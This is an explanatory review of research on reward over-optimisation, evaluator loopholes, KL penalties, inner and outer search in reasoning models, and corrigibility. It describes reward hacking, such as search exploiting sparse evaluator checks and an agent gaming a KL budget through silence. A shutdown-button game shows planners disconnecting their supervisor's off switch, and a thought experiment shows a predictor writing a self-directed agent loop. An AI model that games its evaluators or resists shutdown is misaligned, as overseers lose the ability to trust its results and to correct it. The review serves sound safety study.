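The amount of feedback behind a scorer limits how much optimisation it can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model this with outputs whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A scorer learns from M comparisons, a fraction p of all outputs is relevant to any one prompt, and K is the limit on KL divergence. They prove that

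gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, so the data give no information about the rest. With p = 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7 and the gain is at most 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises this limit to only 4.7. Allowing a KL divergence above the logarithm can't raise it.

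In the matching construction, the score is the average true quality that the data support. A higher score always means higher expected quality, so the gain levels off and never falls. Limited data alone therefore can't cause the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves, which requires a scorer that rates some outputs higher than the data justify.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. The square root of log M fitted these scores far better than growth in proportion to M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 on noiseless labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

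Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally define the decline in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their definition applies to a procedure with one setting, such as n, where increasing the setting raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if there is a threshold beyond which the average true reward is lower than at the threshold, although the proxy score continues to rise.

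For example, let u be an output's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let its true quality be u − u²⁰. Quality then rises with rank until about the 85th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The average quality of best-of-n is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20)

This comes to 0.45 for one sample, peaks at 0.63 for four or five, and falls back to 0.45 at 20. The hacking threshold is between four and five samples, but the proxy score would not show it.

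Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction as the search gets stronger or has a single turning point. It may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This is a weaker result than the name of their main theorem, the "inevitability of reward hacking", suggests. A single turning point makes the best setting easy to find for anyone who can measure the true quality of some outputs.

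Their other remedy, soft best-of-n, draws one of the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), instead of always returning the top one. If λ is zero, the choice is random, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one test, the proxy was wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly 50 samples upwards. In tests where the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best λ was zero, which ignores the proxy.

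### Is best-of-n optimal?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found that even a perfectly chosen n can fall short. Let ε be the scorer's typical error on the original model's outputs, and let C measure how strongly the original model must change to match a good policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-n in average true reward is at most

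C/n + √n × ε

The first term shrinks as the search finds better outputs. The second grows because best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely, including outputs whose scores are badly wrong. The average squared error on the selected outputs can therefore reach n × ε². With the best n, the shortfall is proportional to ε to the power 2/3, while the best possible method's is proportional to ε. If a scorer's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-n improves by a factor of only 100.

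Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic alternative, which multiplies each output's probability by

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where λ makes the new probabilities add up to 1 and β sets the caution. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, much more slowly than an exponential. It also has a maximum that depends on β and not on the number of samples, so extra sampling can't push the guarantee lower.

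They compared the methods on grade-school mathematics with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the original model.

| Size of scorer | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest scorer but made little difference with the stronger ones. The comparison favoured pessimism, since Huang and colleagues tuned β but left n at 8,192. Their theory predicts a small gap between pessimism and best-of-n on such tasks, because best-of-n is close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong.

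Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate and reach a different conclusion. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method can do much worse.

The two results don't contradict each other, but the choice between win rate and average true reward matters for safety. Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward between 0 and 1, and 1% of the selected answers are disasters with a reward of −1,000. The disasters lower the average reward by about 10, but they lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, because each disaster counts as only one lost comparison. Win rate suits a chatbot whose worst answer is merely unhelpful, but average true reward is the better measure when rare failures do serious harm. Huang and colleagues' objection to best-of-n still applies in those cases.

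To prevent hacking under heavy sampling, Sriraman and Block draw N samples and return one at random from the top 1/M of them by score. If M is fixed, the part of their error bound that comes from hacking does not change as N grows. The method is Taylor's quantiliser with q = 1/M, which they reached by different reasoning. Someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where heavy sampling isn't a concern.

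### Loopholes in evaluators

A scorer doesn't have to be a neural network to have errors. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an evolutionary search around language models. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
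2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator scores the new program.
4. A database keeps the strong programs, with some variety among them, for later prompts.

The language model's weights stay the same, but its prompts improve as each round builds on the results of the last. The search can therefore reach programs that the model would practically never write from the original prompt. One of them multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method.

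*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched or improved on many known results, but it also found loopholes in evaluators. Some evaluators checked only a limited number of points for a condition that should hold everywhere, and others used cheap language models to judge part of the answer.

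A search can exploit even a small gap in an evaluator's checks. For example, an evaluator might be meant to confirm that a function is never negative between 0 and 1, but check only the points 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at each of those points, although it is negative everywhere else. Someone is unlikely to submit this function by accident, but a search is more likely to find it if going below zero raises the score.

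An evaluator can close such gaps by using exact arithmetic or by requiring a proof. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so a persuasive but invalid argument gets no credit. With a scorer like this, more search only helps. If a model writes a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce at least one 99.995% of the time, and the checker will recognise it. Systems such as AlphaProof can therefore search very hard without the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

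The checker can't verify that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and a strong search may find the contradiction before the intended proof. The remaining error is in one statement that people can read, so it is much easier to correct than errors spread through a reward model. But few goals outside mathematics and programming have an exact formal statement.

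### Does staying close to the model protect?

Where no such checker exists, the usual safeguard is to limit how far the search or training can move from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had little benefit over stopping training early. The penalty reduced how far training went but did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

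Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise the deeper objection that a penalty keeps the policy close to a model of people, which may differ from the people themselves. Suppose a person never takes a certain harmful action, but the model, trained on limited data, gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time can have a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the person.

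Their theorem concerns the ideal Bayesian predictor that AIXI uses, a mixture of programs weighted towards the shorter ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts human behaviour well. A slightly longer program behaves identically until some event E that has never happened before, and afterwards pursues maximum reward.
2. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can count against the longer one. Its weight relative to the shorter one stays at 2⁻ᴮ or more, where B is the number of extra bits of code.
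3. When E happens, the predictor therefore still gives the reward-maximising behaviour a share of at least 2⁻ᴮ. A policy that switches to this behaviour has a total KL divergence of at most B bits from the predictor.

The extra code has to describe the reward objective, the event, a target for the return, and a general search procedure. If the description takes 30 bits, the penalty for switching is about 21 nats. This penalty applies only once, however long the policy goes on acting. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

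They looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The reward was how positive each reply sounded, and a strict budget limited the agent's total KL divergence over the 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Once both sides were silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time.

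A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of the people in the data than from the model's. Another language model, GPT-3.5, chose the original model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

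It is unclear how far the argument carries over to practical systems, because no computer can run the ideal predictor and a neural network need not assign any probability to "imitate people until E, then maximise reward". The experiment supports the claim that the penalty for departing from a language model is small when the behaviour is simple, even if it is unlike a human's. It doesn't confirm that plans with nearly the highest reward are simple, because silence is simple whatever the reward. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their systems were too weak to show the full failure.

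The theorem also proves only that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, and a search still has to find it. Behaviour that requires 30 bits of divergence from the model has a probability of about one in a billion under it, so best-of-64 would return it less than once in ten million tries. Single-round sampling keeps this protection even if the model is wrong about people, but reinforcement learning and repeated rounds of selection don't, because they can build up the required divergence gradually.

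Finally, the argument assumes that nearly maximal reward is harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes provably causes catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour would be safe under the same conditions. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much like stopping at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve.

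However, declines may differ greatly in size. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's results with the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and with the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The second value is typically far lower because such a course of events undoes what earlier human effort achieved. An over-optimised chatbot answer is usually just a bad answer that a person can ignore. The gold-score experiments are therefore good evidence that declines happen, but much weaker evidence about how bad they could be for an agent that acts in the world.

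One reply to Cohen and colleagues is to keep the KL budget small. This gives up some of the benefit of optimisation, though Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that limited feedback can't justify a large budget anyway. Another reply is to measure distance differently, but the obvious alternative, total variation distance, is worse. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest estimated value, even if the original model is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. A KL limit at least leaves an action impossible if the original model gives it zero probability.

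Cohen and colleagues' own solution is a different predictor, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the human data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the predictor gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, a policy within a given KL budget of this predictor is also within that budget of the real person. The agent asks for help less often over time, but at first a cautious predictor may let it do almost nothing alone. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such a predictor for a language model, so they could not test it.

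## Do current systems search outside the model or inside it?

Search is easiest to limit when a separate program runs it, as in Tree of Thoughts and the other systems of 2023. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 instead tries, checks and backtracks within one long answer, and no outside program compares the attempts. Selection happened earlier, during training, which rewarded correct answers.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* distinguishes outer search from reinforcement learning by what the reward does. In an outer search, the reward guides the work on one problem and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while in reinforcement learning it changes the weights, so its effect carries over to later problems. In two projects from 2024 that connect these approaches, researchers ran ordinary search programs, recorded every step, including dead ends, and trained models on the records.

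### Search records as training text

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with targets from 10 to 100. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A clean solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

A search record for the same puzzle is much longer. It contains five possible first steps and then five continuations of each. The search then returns to its first branch, where 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, and finds that 30 − 12 = 18. Three of the 31 calculations in the record belong to the solution.

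Gandhi and colleagues produced 500,000 such records with 12 simple search strategies, and about 43% of the records never reached the target. They trained one small transformer on these records and another on clean solutions to the same number of puzzles. The model trained on search records solved 51.3% of new puzzles, while the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.7%, even though its training data contained far more correct solutions. Part of the advantage comes from extra computation at run time, since a model that writes out a search can make many attempts in one answer.

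The first model did slightly worse than the average of the search programs it had learned from. Those programs did exact arithmetic automatically, whereas the model had to work out the sums itself and made about two mistakes per record.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, did the same with A\*, an algorithm that finds shortest paths. A\* always explores the position with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The training text records each position A\* adds to its list and each one it explores, followed by the finished plan. In more than 90% of test mazes, the trained models reproduced thousands of tokens of this record without error.

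Lehnert and colleagues then tried to improve on A*:

1. They made A* break ties at random, so that the model learned to write varied records for the same puzzle.
2. The model wrote several records for each training puzzle.
3. A program kept a new record if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the shorter records, and could then repeat the process.

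The resulting model, Searchformer, optimally solved 93.7% of unseen puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. It used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program that supplied the original records. An outer program had selected shorter searches, and training on them made the model's own searches permanently shorter.

Gandhi and colleagues selected for correctness instead. Three rounds of retraining on successful records raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and a form of reinforcement learning raised it by about 6. The improved models also solved roughly 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 original strategies had solved, so the learned search went slightly beyond those strategies.

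### Why DeepSeek dropped the tree

DeepSeek first tried to build its reasoning model along the lines of AlphaZero. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the language model marked off its reasoning steps with tags, and a Monte Carlo tree search guided by a value model looked for answers to training questions. DeepSeek trained both models on the results, then repeated the search with the new versions.

DeepSeek's tree search was hard to scale because text branches far more than a board game does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token steps. DeepSeek capped the number of branches at each node, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning with no better option nearby.

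The other difficulty was training a value model to judge half-finished reasoning accurately. The value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search finds. AlphaGo improved because its value model and its play got better together, but DeepSeek couldn't reproduce that cycle with text.

DeepSeek also gave up on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. It is often unclear where one step of general reasoning ends and the next begins. Automatic labels for whether a step is correct were not good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect in bulk. The models also led to reward hacking, and retraining them to fix this took more computing power.

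*DeepSeek-R1* presents these as setbacks, not as proof that the methods can't work. Tree search with a ready-made value model can still improve answers at run time, and step scorers are useful for reranking finished answers. The unsolved problem was getting the search and the model to keep improving each other. Feng and colleagues had made one round of such training work in 2023, but with a much smaller model and narrower tasks.

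### Reinforcement learning without a tree

The method that replaced the tree is simple. For each training question, the current model writes 16 complete answers. A program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives each answer a reward. An answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

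Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, with limits on the size of each change. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Comparing answers within the group replaces the value model, so no model has to score unfinished answers.

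This also helps explain how backtracking can arise without any search records to copy. An answer that goes wrong earns a reward of 1 if it corrects itself and finishes correctly, and 0 if it carries on. Training therefore favours whatever text tends to precede a recovery. The answers of R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained only this way, grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

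R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method needed a strong starting model. In earlier attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate.

Sampling many answers from an ordinary model is a poor substitute. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same competition only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Each answer starts from scratch, so none can make use of the mistakes in another. GPT-4o differs from R1 in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison because it shares R1's base model but lacks its reasoning training, and it scored 39.2% against R1's 79.8%.

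DeepSeek then used R1's answers much as Gandhi and colleagues had used their search records. It fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. The smaller models learned only to predict the next token, but their training text included reasoning that R1 had developed under a reward. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the same base model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

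Training included a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, so DeepSeek replaced the reference about 25 times. As in AlphaZero's training, the penalty didn't limit the total distance from the original predictor. Gandhi and colleagues also reset their reference model three times, and remark that this amounts to giving less weight to staying close.

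### Formal proof, where outer search has lasted

Both of DeepSeek's difficulties are smaller in a formal language such as Lean. A Lean proof consists of tactics, commands that each carry out one step, so nobody has to decide where a step ends. After each tactic, Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved. A value model still helps to choose between branches, but its mistakes waste time and can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

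AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's method. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it searches over possible proof steps, and each proof that Lean verifies is used to train the language model. The nodes of its search tree are partial proofs, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes AlphaProof's selection rule as being in the same family as AlphaZero's.

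AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof also kept training on variations of the problems that it generated, so reward was changing its weights while the search was still running.

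*Aristotle* (2025), a report from the company Harmonic, describes a system that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. If a tactic splits a claim into two cases, both must be proved. The search therefore picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest case it leaves, because proving the easier one is useless if the hardest fails. The search can also try to prove the opposite of a goal and, if it succeeds, abandon that branch.

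Aristotle searches both outside and inside its language model. It runs a tree search outside the model, and the model is trained to write a hidden chain of reasoning before it proposes each tactic.

More recent work suggests that the outer part can be much simpler when the model inside is strong. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which they tested in four versions:

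| Version | What surrounds the language model |
|---|---|
| Basic | A loop in which Lean checks each draft and its error messages guide the next one |
| With AlphaProof | The same loop, with AlphaProof available to fill gaps in a draft |
| Evolutionary | The loop, plus a shared pool of drafts that other language models rank |
| Full | All of these |

The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of them had been open for 56 years. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic version on the same nine problems, it solved them all, though it cost more on the harder ones. They see a shift from specialised trained systems towards simple loops. But they chose the nine problems because the full version had solved them, so the test doesn't measure how many of the 353 the basic version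 would have solved.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) also reports that the leading systems on PutnamBench, a set of formal mathematics problems, write whole proofs and revise them using Lean's feedback, without building a search tree line by line. Some researchers still use tree search. *NanoProof* (2026) describes one such open prover, which solves 50.8% of a standard set of problems within 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power.

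The failures of AlphaProof Nexus show why the final check in Lean matters. The ranking models compared unfinished drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty. On a sample of unsolved problems, the top-ranked drafts often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the problem. Some relied on "known" results that don't exist. These drafts were no closer to a proof despite their high scores, and Lean never accepted them.

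Lean couldn't catch errors in the problem statements. In two cases, the system found proofs that relied on a reading of "density" that the original question had left open. After people corrected the statements, the system solved the intended versions too.

The case for tree search outside the model is weaker beyond mathematics and programming. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* recommends it mainly where a program can reliably check the final answer, and reports typical gains there of 10–40% over taking the model's most likely answer. Agents that act on websites or in other interactive environments get mixed feedback, so their searches usually combine signs of success with a penalty for each action.

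### What should a tree count?

Some researchers have tried to bring tree search back into training. Plain reinforcement learning tends to stop improving after thousands of steps. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) traces this to too little exploration and adds Monte Carlo tree search to training. Yet tree-based training often does only slightly better than plain sampling. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) offers an explanation based on the visit counts.

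The UCT rule gives each branch a bonus that shrinks as the search visits it. In a tree of text, two branches count as different if their wording differs, even if they follow the same strategy. In one example, branch A solves an equation by substitution and has had eight visits. Branches B and C have had one visit each. B makes the same substitution with different wording, while C uses a different method. UCT gives B and C the same bonus. If A and B shared a count of nine, B's bonus would fall to a third of C's.

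Zhang and colleagues work out the cost of separate counts in a simplified problem, where a program chooses T times between options with uncertain rewards. Regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Suppose poor strategy c has m_c wordings and is worse than the best option by Δ_c on average. For large T,

regret with separate counts ≈ 2 × log T × Σ m_c / Δ_c

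regret with shared counts ≈ 2 × log T × Σ 1 / Δ_c

If every poor strategy has five wordings, counting each wording separately wastes about five times as much reward as counting them together. A second theorem extends the result to trees. Both theorems assume that the program knows which wordings express the same strategy.

In Lean, a program can often tell whether two states are the same. Aristotle merges two states if their remaining goals, assumptions and variable names match. Ordinary prose has no such test, so Zhang and colleagues estimate how familiar a state is from the language model's hidden states, the numbers that the network computes at each token. Each time a state occurs, the program draws a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small extra layer learns to predict the list from the state. If a state has occurred n times, the best prediction is the mean of its n lists, and the squares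 of the mean's entries average 1/n. The program estimates the count by inverting that average. Similar states get similar predictions, so a visit to one wording partly counts as a visit to a similar one.

Updates to one branch carry over weakly to others with the same reasoning pattern. After 16 updates on one branch, the estimated counts of those other branches rose by 5.5%, while the estimated counts of branches with a different pattern fell by 3.2%.

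They tested the method on two small models that could run code, using problems from five recent mathematics competitions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Reinforcement learning | Answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 10.0% | 30.5% |
| None | Standard tree search | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Without a tree | Direct | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| Without a tree | Standard tree search | 27.5% | 59.7% |
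| With a standard tree | Direct | 22.3% | 53.3% |
| With a standard tree | Standard tree search | 27.8% | 62.1% |
| With estimated counts | Standard tree search | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| With estimated counts | Tree search with estimated counts | 32.8% | 66.5% |

Using estimated counts throughout beat the standard tree by 5.0 and 4.4 points. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the gains were only 2.3 and 1.7 points for the two models tested. Those searches had fewer distinct branches, which fits the explanation.

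However, the theorems don't directly explain the gains at run time. Zhang and colleagues freeze the extra layer after training, so its estimates no longer change as the search visits branches. The estimates then act as a fixed bonus for reasoning that was unusual in training, rather than as a count of the current search's visits.

The table also compares the two places where selection can happen. Reinforcement learning without a tree added 11.6 and 21.5 points to direct answers. Using a standard tree in that training added only about another point, but using one at run time added 5.9 and 7.7, so outer search still helped models that had already learned to reason. The run-time comparison favours the tree, because the tree's score is higher for answers that match the most common one so far, whereas direct answers were generated without voting. Before reinforcement learning, however, the same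 search made Qwen3-4B worse.

### What an observer can read and set

A search that runs outside the model leaves a numerical record. The operators of AlphaProof Nexus could read the rating of every draft, stop the search after 3,000 rounds and mark which parts of a file the search could change. They could also replace the ranking models. Removing the search program would leave them with the original language model.

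Operators have less control over a search that happens inside an answer. They can cap the number of tokens, but training determines how the model uses them. On one set of competition problems, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. R1 has no separate scorer to inspect or replace, and to remove the effect of the reward, a developer would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

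The written reasoning shows which approaches the model tried. In Stream of Search, the text includes every position and every return to an earlier branch, so a program can check them. But Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the estimates used to judge which branch looks best, so the network had to learn these internally. To find out how their model searched, they compared the positions it visited with those visited by each of the original strategies. The closest match scored only 0.57, and reinforcement learning moved the model further from those strategies.

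Training for correct answers alone can also make the text harder to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

Many systems now search both outside and inside the model, so a limit on the outer search covers only part of the optimisation. Best-of-64, for example, limits the risk of a harmful output only if that output is rare in the model that proposes the candidates. If reinforcement learning has already made the output common, the limit gives almost no protection.

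## Is a predictor combined with a search procedure an agent with a goal?

In most records of ordinary behaviour, people rarely resist being switched off, so a model of that behaviour should rarely resist either. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond D, January 2024) illustrates this with a small game. Player 1 plays an Atari game for points. Player 2, the supervisor, has a button that cuts Player 1's score to zero and ends the game, and presses it in 1% of games. Player 1 can disconnect the button at any time, without penalty and alongside any other move.

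Suppose a full game scores 100 and a stopped game scores 0. The supervisor presses at random, and 1% of the players in the training data disconnect the button on their first move. Bayes' rule then gives the behaviour of a model conditioned on a score of 100:

P(disconnect | 100) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0101

The model disconnects the button about as often as the players it learned from, because nearly every perfect score came from a player who left it connected. A search that compares average returns always disconnects the button, because the average is 100 with it disconnected and 99 with it connected. The table gives the chance that each procedure disconnects the button, first in the original game and then in a version where disconnecting it loses half a point.

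| Procedure | No cost | Costs half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the data | 1% | 1% |
| Condition on a score of 100 | 1% | 0% |
| Best of 100 plans, scored by average return | 63% | 63% |
| Beam search ranked by the best imagined outcome | Tie | 0% |
| Search that averages over outcomes | 100% | 100% |
| Search that assumes the worst outcome | 100% | 100% |

Best-of-100 disconnects whenever at least one of its 100 sampled plans includes disconnecting, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

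In the second version, optimism bias keeps the program from disconnecting the button. Beam search compares 99.5 points for disconnecting it with 100 for a game in which the supervisor never presses it, as if that outcome were guaranteed. A search that averages over outcomes compares 99.5 with 99 and disconnects the button. Worst-case search would disconnect it even if doing so lost 99 points, because leaving it connected might score 0. The corrections that made the simulated driving safer therefore make a program more likely to resist its supervisor here.

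A penalty for unusual actions can also stop a planner from disconnecting the button, provided the gain from disconnecting is small. Here the average gain is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the rule that Cicero's planner used for its own moves, an action 99 times rarer than the alternative needs a gain of about 0.014, so that planner would leave the button connected. If the supervisor pressed the button in 2% of games, the gain would be 0.02 and the planner would disconnect it.

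### When a conditioned model disconnects too

Readers of the post raised several objections to the claim that conditioning keeps the button safe. One commenter changed the game so that the supervisor might press at every time step. Suppose the chance is 1% per step and the other numbers stay the same. A model conditioned on 100 then disconnects on its first move with the following probability:

| Steps in the game | Games that survive with the button connected | Conditioned model disconnects |
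|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.6% |

In the longest game, nearly every player who reached 100 had disconnected the button, so the model predicts that a successful player will do so. The commenter concluded that conditioned models usually don't respond to rare threats but can learn to get past an obstacle that prevents nearly all success.

Raymond D expects the protection to fail if shutdown takes two presses in a row, and Bayes' rule may explain why. Suppose a second press always follows the first unless the player disconnects the button. After the first press, only players who disconnect it can still score 100. A model conditioned on a score of 100 therefore disconnects the button after every first press, provided a few recorded players did the same. This exception matters because people often give some warning before they switch a system off.

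The same commenter worried about requests for scores that nobody has achieved. If such a score is almost impossible with the button connected, a model that generalises well could infer that the button must be disconnected, even if disconnecting it is rare in the model's data. Raymond D replied that a low starting probability may still keep the action unlikely, but was unsure how models generalise so far beyond their examples and thought the question was partly empirical.

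A commenter also objected that a model repeatedly trained on its own winning games will disconnect more and more often, because players who disconnect are slightly overrepresented among the winners. That is correct, but the speed depends on how often the supervisor stops games. With the original 1% button, each round multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 1/0.99, so reaching even odds takes about 460 rounds. If the supervisor stops half of all games, the odds double each round and pass even after seven rounds.

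The commenter also asked where the training games come from. If a reward-maximising program played them, the button will already be disconnected in most of them, and the conditioned model will copy this. Raymond D accepted that much of the argument depends on the data having a convenient structure.

### Does the danger lie in the agent or in the optimisation?

Every procedure in the first table starts from a model that gives disconnecting a probability of 1%, so the different results come from the procedures and not the model. Some writers on AI safety conclude more broadly that strong optimisation is the source of the danger, and that almost any loop around a capable model can make the combined system an agent.

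In one thought experiment, a developer asks a text predictor with no goals of its own how to get a lot of paper clips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. The developer asks for more creative ideas, and the model writes a short program that repeatedly prompts a language model for ways to get paper clips and runs whatever code comes back. The model produces what a helpful expert might write, and such an expert would know that this program might work, so no hidden motive is needed to explain the output.

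If the developer ran the program, some of its calls might produce code to track the time, store results in a database or shut down duplicate branches. The better-coordinated branches would then displace the others. The collection of programs around the model would be pursuing paper clips, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because it can recommend using a different model. Asking only for advice may not help either, if the best advice involves a dangerous technology.

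A critic objected that this treats agency and optimisation power as independent, which they aren't under any reasonable definition, and that the case rests more on a story than an argument. Others reply that agency is the ability to hit a target in many different environments, and that few abilities are as widely useful, so strong optimisation for almost any purpose will tend to find it.

The shutdown game gives the critic some support. A loop that samples moves from the model and carries them out disconnects in 1% of games. The rate rises when the program compares moves by their results, which also makes the system sensitive to consequences. Here, the same few lines of code produce both agency and optimisation. The thought experiment is more convincing as a warning about who might write those lines, since a capable predictor can write them on request.

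### A predictor designed to have no goal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a predictor designed not to be an agent. They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, a wide enough range of possible actions, and goal-directedness to be a dangerous agent, so removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Their design removes goal-directedness and limits the system's actions to giving probabilities.

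Goal-directedness here means a preference for one outcome over another that accuracy alone doesn't require. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would if its training gave one class double weight. A language model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning usually give it goals later. Even without them, a program can write a goal into the prompt at every step and carry out the model's replies.

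Scientist AI has two parts. One proposes theories about the causes of its observations and weights them by how well they fit the data and how simple they are. The other uses these theories to give the probability that an answer is correct. Each query starts with no memory of earlier ones, because a system needs some lasting state to keep a goal.

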